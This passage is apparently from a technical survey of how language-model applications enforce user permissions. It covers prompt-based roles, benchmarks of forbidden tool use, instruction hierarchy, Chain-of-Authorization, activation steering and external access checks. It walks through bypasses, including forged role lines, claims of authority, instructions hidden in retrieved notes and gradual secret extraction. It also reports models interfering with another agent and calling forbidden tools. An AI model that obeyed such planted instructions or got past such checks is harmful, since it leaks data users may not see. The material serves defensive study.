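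Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 trials when it was competing with the other agent and the software listed the forbidden action along with its benefits. It never interfered when the action was missing from the list, even though the tool was still available. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 trials in the same setup, whereas older models did so in about nine out of ten. The small models' results on mismatched users may therefore be a poor predictor of how current models behave.

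Even so, Kanchi found that when the newer models explained their refusals, they mostly cited harm to the other agent and seldom the limits of their assignment. A hospital clerk's request for a patient's summary may show no sign of harm, so to refuse it the model would have to check what the clerk is allowed to see.

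## How users and outside text get past a permission in the prompt

To refuse an office clerk who asks for a patient's summary, a model must find the clerk's permission in its prompt, work out which permission the request requires, compare the two and act on the result. Models make mistakes in this process even with honest users. A clerk determined to see the summary can try to cause those mistakes, and so can anyone able to write a document the model will read.

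| Bypass | What happens | Step it defeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim of higher authority | the clerk claims to be a manager, or to have a manager's approval | finding the user's permission |
| Imitated credential | the clerk types a line that looks like the application's own role line | finding the user's permission |
| Implied request | the clerk describes a need that only the forbidden record can meet | working out what the request requires |
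| Multi-step request | the clerk starts with a permitted task and adds a forbidden one | working out what the whole request requires |
| Persuasion | the clerk gives reasons for an exception | acting on the result |
| Instruction hidden in retrieved text | a document tells the model to do something the user never asked for | none of the four, because the check treats the instruction as the user's own |
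| Disclosure of a secret | the model reveals a key or restricted information from its prompt | none of the four, because the attacker gets a valid credential or the information itself |

### Two hundred requests for forbidden tools

Uppala compared several of these bypasses on agents that select tools. The test used a registry of 507 tools from services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, with each tool assigned to a domain such as payments or analytics. In every task, an agent with permission for one domain received a request that required a tool from another. For example, an analytics agent was asked to issue a refund. The model received 71 to 182 tools from the two domains combined.

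Uppala wrote 200 tasks by hand, 50 in each of four categories. Direct requests name the forbidden operation. Implied requests describe a situation that calls for it, such as an audit that found people with access they should not have. In authority requests, the user claims a senior position or prior approval. Multi-step requests start with a harmless task and lead to a forbidden one, such as merging a code change and then testing it by charging an account.

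Each model attempted every task twice, once with no guidance and once with a system prompt that listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others. The unauthorised invocation rate is the share of tasks in which the model selected a forbidden tool. The table shows this rate first without the list, then with it.

| Tasks | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
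| Direct request | 52% / 34% | 62% / 6% | 58% / 12% |
| Implied request | 52% / 58% | 82% / 6% | 82% / 12% |
| Authority claim | 56% / 34% | 84% / 4% | 96% / 22% |
| Multi-step request | 34% / 22% | 36% / 0% | 38% / 0% |
| All 200 tasks | 48.5% / 37.0% | 66.0% / 4.0% | 68.5% / 11.5% |

In Uppala's tests, models chose forbidden tools in 4% to 37% of scenarios when the prompt told them not to use the tools, and in 48% to 68% when it gave no guidance. In the abstract, Uppala mistakenly writes that the higher range occurred "even when explicitly instructed not to", which contradicts the paper's own description of the test conditions.

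The 96% figure for authority claims, also in the abstract, needs the same correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no list of permitted tools in those runs, so the claim of authority had no rule to override. An urgent refund request calls for the refund tool whether it comes from the chief financial officer or an intern. The 22% figure is more useful because in those cases the model had a rule and broke it.

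Even the 22% doesn't measure the effect of the claim itself, because each category contains different tasks and Uppala didn't test the same requests without the claim. With the allowlist in place, Haiku chose a forbidden tool in 11 of the 50 authority tasks and 6 of the 50 direct ones, a gap that chance could explain. The other two models did no worse on authority claims than on direct requests. With an allowlist, then, only one of the three models did worst on authority claims, which Uppala calls the most dangerous category.

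Qwen did worst on implied requests, choosing a forbidden tool slightly more often with the list than without it. With the list, the other models did no worse on implied requests than on direct ones, so indirect wording seems to be a weakness of only some models.

The zeros for multi-step requests are less reassuring than they look. The published example puts both steps into one instruction. If the test recorded only the model's next tool call, a model could pass by starting with the permitted step, even if it would have gone on to the forbidden one. In the multi-user tests by Yang, Zhu and colleagues, privacy violations rose as the conversation went on, which suggests that later steps should be tested separately.

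All the rates are probably also inflated because Uppala configured the software so that the model had to call a tool. The analytics agent should decline a refund request, but it could only choose between a permitted tool that didn't suit the request and a forbidden one that did.

Uppala also ran a version in which the models could choose not to call a tool. With the allowlist, Haiku made no call on 99% of the 100 requests that the agent's permitted tools could not satisfy, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Llama had nevertheless chosen the fewest forbidden tools when a call was required. Uppala doesn't give an unauthorised invocation rate for this version, so Llama's calls may have gone to permitted tools.

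Haiku's 99% suggests that it would break the rule much less often in ordinary use than the main table indicates. But the 99% may partly reflect a tendency to avoid calling tools, since the model completed only 19% of 140 permitted requests exactly as intended.

### Forged credentials and arguments for an exception

Suppose the application writes "The current user is an office clerk" in the system prompt, and the clerk types that they are covering for a clinician today. The model now has two statements about the user. Nothing in the token sequence forces it to rely on the one in the system prompt, and the clerk's is more recent and more specific.

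An imitated credential puts the same false statement in the application's own format, so the model may mistake it for a line the software wrote. An application can find and remove copies of its own markers and role lines in users' messages. Exact matching is unlikely to be enough, because models often accept a misspelt role name as valid and would presumably accept a slightly altered role line too. Few tests measure this bypass on its own, and the injection test by Almheiri and colleagues mixes forged role lines with other attacks.

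Software can't filter out a plain claim of authority so easily, because the claim is an ordinary sentence and is sometimes true, as when a clerk has been promoted or is covering for a colleague. The operator's best course is to have the model ignore all such claims and send the user to whoever can change the role in the hospital's records. If the change was genuine, the next prompt will then contain the new role.

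A user can persuade a model to make an exception without misstating any facts. For example, a hospital clerk might admit to being a clerk but argue that a patient is in danger and no clinician is answering the phone. The model may correctly conclude that the policy forbids the request and still answer it. A conventional access check can't be persuaded because it doesn't take reasons as input. If the hospital wants an emergency exception, it can define one in software, which can log each use.

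There is little published evidence on whether persuasion can get a model to ignore permissions. Li and colleagues tried persuasive rewrites on their retrained SudoLM models, but those models already answered most users who had the wrong label, so the rewrites could do little to raise that share. The jailbreak test on sudoLLM also attacked the last step, but it used the start of an answer instead of an argument.

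### The instruction hierarchy

Some developers train models to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output. They call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising the idea.

A developer can teach the hierarchy by training a model on conversations in which two messages conflict, so that it becomes more likely to follow the higher-ranking one. This gives the model a tendency, but doesn't add a component that uses the role markers to discard lower-ranking requests. The model still has to recognise each conflict and apply what it learned to conflicts that look different from the training examples.

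How reliably models put a system rule above a user's request depends heavily on the rule's subject. McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between the two. On average, the models kept to a permitted list of topics 97% of the time but obeyed an order to use no tools only 53% of the time.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, had found much lower figures with older models. They took 100 writing tasks and put contradictory formatting rules in the system and user messages, such as a minimum of ten sentences in one and fewer than five in the other. Six models, including GPT-4o, followed the system's rule in only 9.6% to 45.8% of responses on average. The same models followed such rules 75% to 91% of the time when nothing contradicted them. Adding a sentence saying that the system's rule must always apply raised GPT-4o's rate from 47% to 64% on the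 simpler prompts. Without that sentence, GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in only 12% of its responses, so a reader would usually have had no sign that the model had not followed one of the rules.

These results may exaggerate how readily the same models would have broken an access rule. A user who asks for a shorter blog post isn't attacking the system, so a model could sensibly agree and still enforce a restriction on salary data. In the 2026 results, the models that McCauley and colleagues tested followed the system's formatting rules 84.5% of the time, which is far better than the earlier results on comparable rules, although the two tests use different prompts and scoring.

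The part of the 2026 test about permission rules is more relevant here, and the table shows how often selected models passed it. In the first pair of columns, a user asks the model to break the operator's rule. In the second pair, the user's request is harmless, but a tool's output contains an instruction the user never gave.

| Model | User against system: which tools to use | User against system: disclosure | Tool output against user: actions | Tool output against user: disclosure |
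| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 100.0% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.6% | 96.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.9% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.1% | 99.3% | 90.8% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 94.2% | 68.5% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 41.3% | 70.7% | 49.3% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 41.3% | 56.0% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| *Average of all 32* | *71.0%* | *82.0%* | *77.7%* | *80.3%* |

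Restrictions on which tools the model may use had the lowest average of the six kinds of system rule. Models obeyed a ban on one named tool 89.5% of the time, a rule that allowed only certain tools (an allowlist) 70.4% of the time, and a ban on all tools 53.2% of the time. This may be because a ban on one tool often leaves another way to do what the user wants, while a ban on all tools leaves none. Uppala's tasks, which used allowlists, were built to create this conflict between the rule and the user's request.

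The models behind this average performed very differently. GPT 5.4 passed every test of tool restrictions in all five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never followed an instruction in tool output, yet users got past its tool restrictions in about 18% of cases. Grok 4.20 had the opposite weakness. An operator can't use a model's results in one half of the table to predict its results in the other.

The wording of a rule also affects how often models follow it. McCauley and colleagues wrote each system rule at several levels of firmness. For direct requests to break a rule, average compliance with the rule was 78.3% when the prompt only stated it. It rose to 93.2% when the prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule and to refuse encoded versions of the forbidden content. Qwen 3 235B's compliance rose from 33% to 71%. Some of that gain could come from a general shift towards refusing,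 like the one Gupta and Tanwisuth measured for harmful requests, but the operator only has to add a few sentences to get it.

Also requiring a scripted refusal lowered the average to 85.0%. A response now had to both obey the rule and give the scripted refusal, so the drop does not mean that the models broke the rule more often. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 89% to 41% under this stricter scoring.

The hierarchy is also limited because it ranks messages and not people. The clinician and the clerk both write in the user's role, so their messages have the same rank. Even a model that always puts the system prompt first has to work out what the prompt's policy means for this user and this request. If a clerk claims to be covering for a clinician, the claim contradicts no instruction, so the model could accept it as a new fact and apply the operator's policy accordingly. A prompt that relies on a role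 line should therefore state that nothing in the conversation can change the user's role.

### Outside text that borrows a user's authority

Security engineers call an intermediary a "confused deputy" when it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Surapani and colleagues apply the term to agents. An agent reads text from many sources and acts with the permissions of its user or of the account it runs under. If it obeys an instruction in a document, whoever wrote the document has used those permissions through the agent.

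The clerk at the hospital could do this without claiming to be anyone else. Clerks can write appointment notes, so this one could hide an instruction in a note, telling the assistant to copy the patient's laboratory results into the appointments record. Nothing happens when the clerk reads the note. But when a clinician later asks for the patient's summary, the assistant retrieves the note along with everything else. If it follows the instruction, it copies the results into a record that the clerk is allowed to open.

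The clinician holds the labels for laboratory results and appointments, so $C_{req} \subseteq C_u$ is true for both the summary and the copying. The model could apply the subset rule perfectly and still leak the results, because the rule compares the action with the user's permissions but doesn't check whether the user asked for it. Ordinary software that checked the clinician's rights before each action would also approve the copying.

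Surapani and colleagues argue that an authorisation decision needs one record of who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and another of where each piece of text came from and where it may go. An email inbox appears in both, since the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can leave instructions in it. A role line in a system prompt supplies only part of the first record and none of the second.

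A simpler version of the problem occurs when the assistant has its own login to the records system, with access to every patient. The clerk then doesn't need a hidden instruction. If the clerk can get the model to fetch the record, the records system will allow it because the assistant's account has access.

McCauley and colleagues planted instructions in emails, calendars, files and web pages. They also planted them in material that three simulated agents had to read for their work: a code repository's introduction, a product description and a support ticket. The models resisted orders to close other people's tickets 94% of the time and orders to reveal another ticket's details 87% of the time. They resisted a less alarming instruction, to misreport what the source contained, only 45% of the time. In a hospital, following such an instruction could produce a summary with the wrong dose.

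A warning in the system prompt about untrusted tool output helped some models substantially but did not help others. A detailed warning raised Grok 4.20's average over all the planted instructions from 31% to 89%, while Qwen 3 235B's stayed at about 5%.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on 1,824 scenarios, which is strong evidence that it resists the kinds of instructions tested. But McCauley and colleagues generated the scenarios from templates, with four ways of presenting each instruction. A fixed set of tests can't measure resistance to an attacker who revises each attempt after seeing how the model responds.

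It is unclear how often this happens outside laboratories. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners again ranked prompt injection first in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few clean cases reach public databases because security teams work hard to stop it. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried it.

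The list has better support for a related risk, excessive agency, which covers agents with more tools, permissions or freedom than they need. It rose from sixth place to third. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. For prompt injection, OWASP advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model can do and where its output can go.

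### Secrets and rules held in the prompt

If a permission depends on a secret, such as SudoLM's key, a user who gets the model to repeat the secret can use it without tricking the model again. The model is then following its rules correctly when it answers, so firm instructions and careful training don't help.

A leaked policy grants nothing by itself. OWASP's 2025 page on system prompt leakage gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt contains a customer's daily transaction limit of $5,000 and total loan limit of $10,000, and warns that knowing these figures could help an attacker exceed them. That can happen only if the model, rather than the bank's payment software, enforces the limits. Similarly, an attacker can learn which role to claim from a leaked description of what an administrator may do, but the claim works only if the model accepts it without software checking the user's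 actual role.

OWASP warns that even if the prompt's wording never leaks, attackers can learn many of its rules by sending requests and seeing which ones the model refuses. It recommends keeping roles and authorisation out of the prompt and having an independent system inspect the model's output, even if the model has been trained on what to withhold. The authorisation checks outside the model should give the same result for the same request, and auditors should be able to review them.

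Where tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with only the privileges its task requires. For the hospital, that would mean one assistant for clerks and another for clinicians, instead of one assistant with a line in its prompt identifying the user as a clerk or a clinician.

The 2026 list widens the category to cover everything the application gives the model without showing it to the user, including retrieved policy text and tool descriptions, according to *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide to the new entry by the training company SecureFlag. A tool description can help an attacker even if it contains no password. In Uppala's tests, the models' input included the names and parameters of forbidden tools alongside the permitted ones, so a user who got such a model to list its tools would know which forbidden ones to ask for. SecureFlag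 recommends showing the model only the tools that a task needs, and leaving authorisation requirements and hints about roles out of their descriptions.

A model can also leak a secret without stating it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal something in its prompt, its harmless replies carry some information about the secret. For example, the clerk might ask a legitimate question about how long to book for a patient's next appointment. If the model has the consultation notes in its input, it may suggest a longer slot because of a diagnosis that it would refuse to name.

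Each such hint reveals little, but an attacker can combine many of them. A nine-digit number contains about 30 bits of information. If each reply revealed a tenth of a bit that no other reply had revealed, 300 replies would be enough to determine the number. The attacker would still need to know which questions to ask and how to interpret the answers. The researchers trained an adversary to do this using reinforcement learning, which improves a model by trial and error. It extracted complete US Social Security numbers from agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

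In *IH-Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 96% of the disclosure-rule tests in which users tried to get the information, and all of those in which the instructions came from tool output. This is consistent with the adversary's success, because the benchmark checks whether the model gives up the information when asked, and the adversary didn't need the model to do that. A filter that searches the output for the number can also miss the leak, because no single reply has to contain the number. The researchers suggest that a defence may need mathematical limits on how much the output can reveal. If the user has no right to see a record, the hospital can more simply leave it out of the prompt.

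## Training a model to write out the permission check before it answers

Small models often answer users whose permission is valid but covers the wrong subject, apparently without comparing that permission with what the request requires. In Chain-of-Authorization (March 2026), Li and colleagues fine-tune a model to write out this comparison before it responds. The model reads the permission labels in its input, lists the labels the request requires and the labels the user holds, writes a decision, and then answers or refuses. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to conflicts between system and user messages, using reinforcement learning to teach models to work out which instruction has priority before they act.

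### The written check

The check follows a fixed template. Suppose three users ask the WMDP question about how a polymorphic virus avoids detection. The model should complete the template like this:

| Line | User cleared for Cyber-Security | User cleared for Biology | Public user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission the prompt requires | Cyber-Security | Cyber-Security | Cyber-Security |
| Permission the user holds | Cyber-Security | Biology | public |
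| Decision | match | mismatch | no permission |
| Response | the answer | "Sorry, I cannot tell you this." | "Sorry, I cannot tell you this." |

The model copies the user's label from the system prompt but has to infer the label required to answer the question, unless the question concerns a document or tool that has its own label.

Writing these lines should make the comparison easier because both labels are then a few tokens apart in the text the model has just written. Otherwise, the model has to make the whole comparison before it produces the first word of its answer.

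Let $X$ be the input, $T$ the written check and $Y$ the response. The probability that the model writes a particular check and then a particular response is

$$\pi_\theta(Y, T \mid X) = \pi_\theta(T \mid X) \cdot \pi_\theta(Y \mid X, T)$$

This formula is true of any model that writes a check before its response, even if the response does not depend on the check. Training has to create that dependence. Without it, a model could write "mismatch" and answer anyway, much as Mistral 7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" in the database tests and then produced the forbidden query.

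For that training, Li and colleagues turn ordinary questions and answers into three kinds of example:

- In a matched example, the check ends in a match and the response is the real answer.
- In a mismatched example, the user gets randomly chosen labels that do not cover the request. The check records the mismatch, and the response is a randomly chosen refusal.
- In a public example, the user has only the public label, and the response is again a refusal.

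The model then learns to reproduce the check and the response together, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(X,T,Y)} \log \pi_\theta(Y, T \mid X)$$

For a single example, the loss is the sum of $-\log \pi_\theta(T \mid X)$ for the permission check and $-\log \pi_\theta(Y \mid X, T)$ for the response. If the model gives the correct check a probability of 0.9 and the correct response a probability of 0.5 given that check, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80. The loss has no separate penalty for leaking, so the model learns to refuse only because a refusal always follows a mismatch or a lack of permission in the training data.

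### Accuracy and refusals on five datasets

Li and colleagues trained three models on five datasets. WMDP and MMLU test knowledge stored in the weights. The questions in SQuAD and COVID-QA are about a supplied document, and the document's title is its label. In Mobile-Actions, the model has to call a phone tool, and each tool needs two labels, one for the kind of object (such as communication) and one for reading or writing.

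The table gives accuracy for matched users, first after ordinary fine-tuning on the task with no access control, then with the written check.

| Dataset | Labels | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP | 3 | 61.8 / 59.6 | 68.2 / 67.8 | 67.5 / 69.0 |
| MMLU | 57 | 59.5 / 56.4 | 69.5 / 62.9 | 67.3 / 57.0 |
| SQuAD | 100 | 86.6 / 84.7 | 89.5 / 86.1 | 89.7 / 83.2 |
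| COVID-QA | 1,234 | 63.2 / 60.9 | 67.6 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 57.9 |
| Mobile-Actions | 5 | 95.2 / 94.5 | 95.3 / 95.0 | 95.8 / 96.1 |

Li and colleagues describe the two sets of results as nearly identical, which is fair for WMDP and Mobile-Actions. But Mistral lost 10 points on MMLU and 8 on COVID-QA, and the average loss over all 15 comparisons is 3.3 points. On MMLU, Llama with the written check scored about the same as it had before any fine-tuning (62%).

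Some of the loss may be over-refusal, since a refused question counts as a wrong answer. MMLU has separate labels for neighbouring subjects such as high-school and college biology, and a model that picks the wrong one will refuse an authorised user. A separate classifier that Li and colleagues trained to guess the required label had a similar problem. Adding it lowered scores by 13 to 14 points on MMLU, compared with less than 3 on WMDP. Wrong guesses about the label can't explain the losses on SQuAD and COVID-QA, because there the model can read the required label in the input.

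The refusal results are much more impressive. The trained models refused nearly 100% of both mismatched and public requests across all five datasets. COVID-QA is the most convincing case because it has too many labels for the model to have memorised which pairs match.

On WMDP, Li and colleagues also tried the attacks that they used on their retrained SudoLM models. Mismatched users got past the written check in at most 0.27% of cases, or two questions out of 732, on any model and under any attack. The same was true of public users on Llama and Mistral. Qwen3 1.7B was the exception:

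| Attack by a public user | Forbidden requests that Qwen3 1.7B did not refuse |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6.5% |
| Prefix injection | 6.8% |
| Style injection | 9.1% |
| Five persuasive rewrites (range) | 4.5–5.6% |
| PAIR | 0.7% |

Most of these failures occur without an attack. The same model refused 99.9% of mismatched requests, which is surprising because a public user should be easier to refuse. For public users, the retrained SudoLM version of Qwen had fewer failures in seven of the nine attack conditions (counting no attack as one), so the written check's advantage on that model is almost entirely with mismatched users. The rates alone don't show whether Qwen misread the public label, wrote the right decision and ignored it, or refused without the word "Sorry", which Li and colleagues used to count refusals. The written checks for those 48 or so questions would show which of these happened.

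It is less clear whether writing the check produced the good results. The retrained SudoLM is a poor comparison because its training data may not have included mismatched users, and Li and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning is another because it included no permissions. Isolating the effect would require a model trained on the same matched, mismatched and public examples without the written check, and that comparison is missing. The closest substitute is the set of role-aware models that Almheiri and colleagues trained on mismatched examples without a written check, which refused only about 70% of mismatched requests. But those models had to memorise what each of 20 roles could see, whereas here the model only has to find one label in a set.

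The test questions also come from the same collections as the training questions and use the same labels. The fine-tuned text-to-SQL models did just as well under those conditions but badly on unfamiliar databases. It is not known whether a model trained to write the check on WMDP would still write it correctly for hospital records.

### Forcing the model to write a false check

Li and colleagues used the Qwen model they had trained on WMDP to test whether the response depends on the check. They started with users who had the right permission, then inserted a false statement at one of four points: the user's permission in the system prompt, the required permission, the permission the user holds, or the decision. The refusal rate rose from 0% to 100% whichever point they chose.

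The result from changing the system prompt is weak evidence, because the model should refuse a user whose label in the prompt doesn't match. The other three results are better evidence. When the written decision is "mismatch", the model refuses even a user whose label in the prompt is correct, so it is following the check over the prompt. The results with false label lines also suggest that the model compares the labels it has written rather than just reciting a decision it had already reached.

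All of these changes turn an answer into a refusal. Getting past the control means turning a refusal into an answer, and Li and colleagues report no test of that. For a user without permission, the chance of a false permit is

$$P(\text{false permit}) = m \cdot a + (1 - m) \cdot b$$

where $m$ is the chance that the model wrongly writes "match", $a$ is the chance that it answers after writing "match", and $b$ is the chance that it answers after correctly deciding to refuse. The intervention bears on $b$. It suggests that the model almost never answers after writing "mismatch". Nobody has measured $a$.

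In ordinary use, the false permit rate is low whatever the value of $a$. If $m$ and $b$ are both 0.1%, the rate is 0.1% when $a$ is zero and 0.2% when $a$ is one. But if an attacker can make the model write "match", $m$ becomes 1 and the false permit rate equals $a$.

I guess that $a$ is high, because in training a real answer always follows "match", and the experiment shows that the model relies more on its check than on its prompt. It might still refuse because of the Biology label in the system prompt. This would be easy to test by writing "match" into the check for a user cleared for biology who asks a cybersecurity question, and counting how often the model answers.

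An attacker could do the same thing through any interface that lets the caller supply the start of the model's reply, as in the jailbreak test on sudoLLM. A user who can only type messages would have to persuade the model to write the false line itself. The closest attack Li and colleagues tried was prefix injection, which asks the model to begin its reply with particular words, and it barely worked. They don't describe any attack in which the user types a fake permission label or dictates the wording of the check.

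Studies of reasoning models conflict on how much the written reasoning controls whether a model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that the decision to refuse or comply can already be read from the model's hidden state at the first token of its reasoning, and that later deliberation has little influence. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that some models recognise a harmful request throughout their reasoning but then comply because the internal signal for refusal drops sharply at the end. However, *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that in another model the written reasoning carries part of the decision, including when it changes from refusing to complying. These models were judging harmful requests and had not been trained to write a permission check, so none of the results transfers directly.

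Li and colleagues also plotted the trained model's hidden states. The states for matched, mismatched and public cases still overlap at the end of the prompt, but they form three separate clusters at the end of the check. The researchers take this as evidence that the model has worked out the user's authorisation. But by then the model has just written "match", "mismatch" or "no permission", and different words would produce different hidden states anyway.

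An auditor who finds a leak can read the written check to see whether the model misjudged what permission the request required, misread the user's label or compared the two incorrectly. The check relies on the label in the prompt, so an outdated label can let the wrong user through even when the model makes no mistake.

### Activation-Space Anchored Access Control

A model trained with Chain-of-Authorization either answers or refuses. Many real policies require partial answers, such as giving the medical student the consultation notes without the laboratory results. Two related methods from a group at the University of Science and Technology of China aim to produce partial answers by changing the model's hidden states. In both, software chooses the change according to the user's permission. A user who types a fake role line may still influence the model, but can't alter which change the software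 applies.

Zhang and colleagues designed Activation-Space Anchored Access Control to work without fine-tuning. It relies on the finding that hidden states form clusters according to the permission in the prompt. The preparation has three steps:

1. For each layer, the researchers measure how well a simple classifier can tell the permissions apart and how distinct the clusters are. They keep the layers with the highest combined score, which are layers 11 to 13 in Llama 3 8B.
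2. For each permission $p$, they average the hidden states at the last token of a set of example questions. This average, $c_p$, is the permission's anchor.
3. They set two thresholds on a risk score, which is the weighted sum, over the chosen layers, of the distance between a new question's hidden state $h$ and the anchor for the user's permission.

When a question arrives, the software computes its risk score. Below the lower threshold, the model answers normally. Above the upper one, the software stops the model and returns a refusal. In between, it changes the hidden state at each chosen layer to

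$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\,(c_p - h) - \beta \sum_{j} (c_j - h)$$

where $j$ runs over the permissions the user lacks. The term with $\alpha$ pulls the state towards the user's own anchor, and the term with $\beta$ pushes it away from the others. The default values are $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.02$. For a user with one permission out of five, the formula then works out as $0.48h + 0.6c_p - 0.02\sum_j c_j$, so the change replaces roughly half of the original state with the average for the user's department.

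The risk score depends on distance from an average, so an unusual question can get a high score even when the user is allowed to ask it. Zhang and colleagues set the lower threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for authorised requests, which means that about one in twenty authorised requests in the calibration data scores high enough for the software to intervene.

The test used 11,000 invented business questions, each with a different reference answer for human resources, finance, legal, sales, and research and development. The violation rate is a normalised count of terms that the user's department should not see. Attack success is the share of role-impersonation prompts that got past the permission controls.

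| Model | Violation rate: written policy / steering | Attack success: written policy / steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1% / 0.7% | 27.8% / 9.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% / 0.9% | 27.8% / 10.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.3% / 0.5% | 31.0% / 8.4% |

The paper reports reductions of up to 86.5% in violations and 90.7% in successful attacks, compared with a prompt that does not mention permissions. Compared with a written policy, steering cut successful attacks by 64% to 73%. Steering also made responses 10% to 25% slower than the prompt without permissions did, and Gemma's answers met authorised users' needs 75% of the time, compared with 81% under the written policy.

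It is unclear how much of the gain comes from steering. When Zhang and colleagues set the pull towards the user's anchor to zero, the violation rate was 1.3%, the same as at the default strength. Removing the push away from other anchors also left the rate unchanged, at 2.0%. They report no run with both the pull and the push switched off, so the refusals above the upper threshold could account for much of the protection.

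The assumed attacker has a real low-privilege account and can send unlimited prompts, revising them after each response, but cannot steal another user's login or tamper with the model or the policy. The published tests are narrower and mainly cover role impersonation and obfuscated instructions, each in a single turn. The method does not track small pieces of information that an employee collects over a long conversation.

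### PERMIT

PERMIT (Sun et al., May 2026) learns the change to the hidden state from examples instead of calculating it from averages, and keeps the model's own weights fixed. It confines its changes to a small subspace because a few directions account for most of the difference between permissions.

At layer 20, a learned matrix $R$ reduces the hidden state $h$ to 32 numbers, $z = Rh$. For permission $k$, the main version of the method adjusts those numbers and adds the difference back to the full hidden state:

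$$\tilde{z} = W_k z + b_k, \qquad \hat{h} = h + \alpha R^{\top}(\tilde{z} - z)$$

All permissions share $R$, but each has its own $W_k$ and $b_k$. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, $R$ contains 131,072 numbers and each permission adds 1,056. A second version, called gated, multiplies each of the 32 numbers by a learned value between 0 and 1, so it can only weaken a direction or leave it nearly unchanged. Both versions set $\alpha$ to 0.5, because weaker settings leaked more and stronger ones also removed authorised information.

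The training examples pair a question and a medical record with an answer that reveals only what the user may see. Sun and colleagues took records from MedicalSys, a dataset with four hospital roles, and added four levels of access for each role. In one example, the user asks for a patient's personal details. At the lowest level, the answer reveals only that the visit concerned the patient's health. The next level adds age, sex and symptoms, the third adds the patient's name, and the highest adds the address and telephone number.

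The leakage rate is the share of responses containing any forbidden field. F1 here measures how well the response reproduces the authorised facts. It evidently ignores leaks, since the uncontrolled Llama has the best score. The attack in the last column is an instruction to the model to ignore its rules or pretend that the user has a higher access level.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: leakage / F1 | Qwen2.5 7B: leakage / F1 | Llama under attack: leakage |
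| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No permission rules | 96.8% / 0.853 | 97.0% / 0.773 | not reported |
| Rules in the system prompt | 9.0% / 0.832 | 42.2% / 0.538 | 14.0% |
| ControlNet | 1.0% / 0.616 | 17.7% / 0.617 | 7.8% |
| PERMIT, main version | 0.0% / 0.828 | 2.5% / 0.804 | 1.0% |
| PERMIT, gated version | 0.1% / 0.819 | 11.0% / 0.711 | 2.2% |

On Llama, PERMIT eliminated the measured leaks while keeping almost all of the authorised content. On Qwen, it did far better than written rules on both measures. ControlNet, an earlier method that also acts on hidden states, leaked little on Llama but withheld much of the content users were authorised to see.

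The comparison somewhat favours PERMIT because it learned from about 2,400 examples of correct answers for each access level, while the model with written rules had no such training. Sun and colleagues also trained ControlNet, but to steer the model towards refusals or safe responses, which lowers its F1 whenever the right response is a partial answer. They report no ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, so the results don't show that changing hidden states works better than fine-tuning. PERMIT's practical advantages are a stronger argument for choosing it over fine-tuning. It trains in about two hours on one graphics processor, and an operator can switch permissions by swapping a thousand numbers.

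The leakage score also relies on exact text matches, so a response that paraphrases a forbidden diagnosis, or gives enough detail for the user to infer it, would count as safe. Sun and colleagues ran the attacks only on Llama, where written rules were already fairly effective, and not on Qwen, where PERMIT still leaked without any attack.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues do not define an attacker in advance. They assume that the application supplies the correct permission, and they warn that someone who adapts to the method may find behaviour the paper's tests missed. The patient's full record is in the prompt at every access level. Sun and colleagues therefore claim no formal guarantee and recommend PERMIT as an addition to existing access controls, not a replacement.

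## Enforcing permissions outside the model, and what that guarantees

Instead of relying on a model to guard a record in its prompt, the hospital's software can leave the record out whenever the user may not read it. Software can make this kind of check at several points between the user and the data:

| Where the check sits | What it withholds | What has to be right | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
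| Document search | passages the user may not read | the user's identity and each document's label | facts the model already knows |
| List of tools | tools the user or agent may not call | each tool's tag | misuse of a permitted tool |
| Each tool call | operations the policy forbids | the policy and the call's details | harmful sequences of permitted calls |
| Database | forbidden tables, columns or rows | the account that runs the query | wrong answers built from permitted data |
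| Separate models or adapters | facts learned from restricted training data | the sorting of the training data | facts in the shared base model |

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to check permissions. A check close to the model can use the conversation and the task, but a call that reaches the tool by another route bypasses it. A check at the database or application is much harder to bypass, but it can often use only the identity of the account that sent the request. They recommend placing checks at several of these points.

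### Documents and databases

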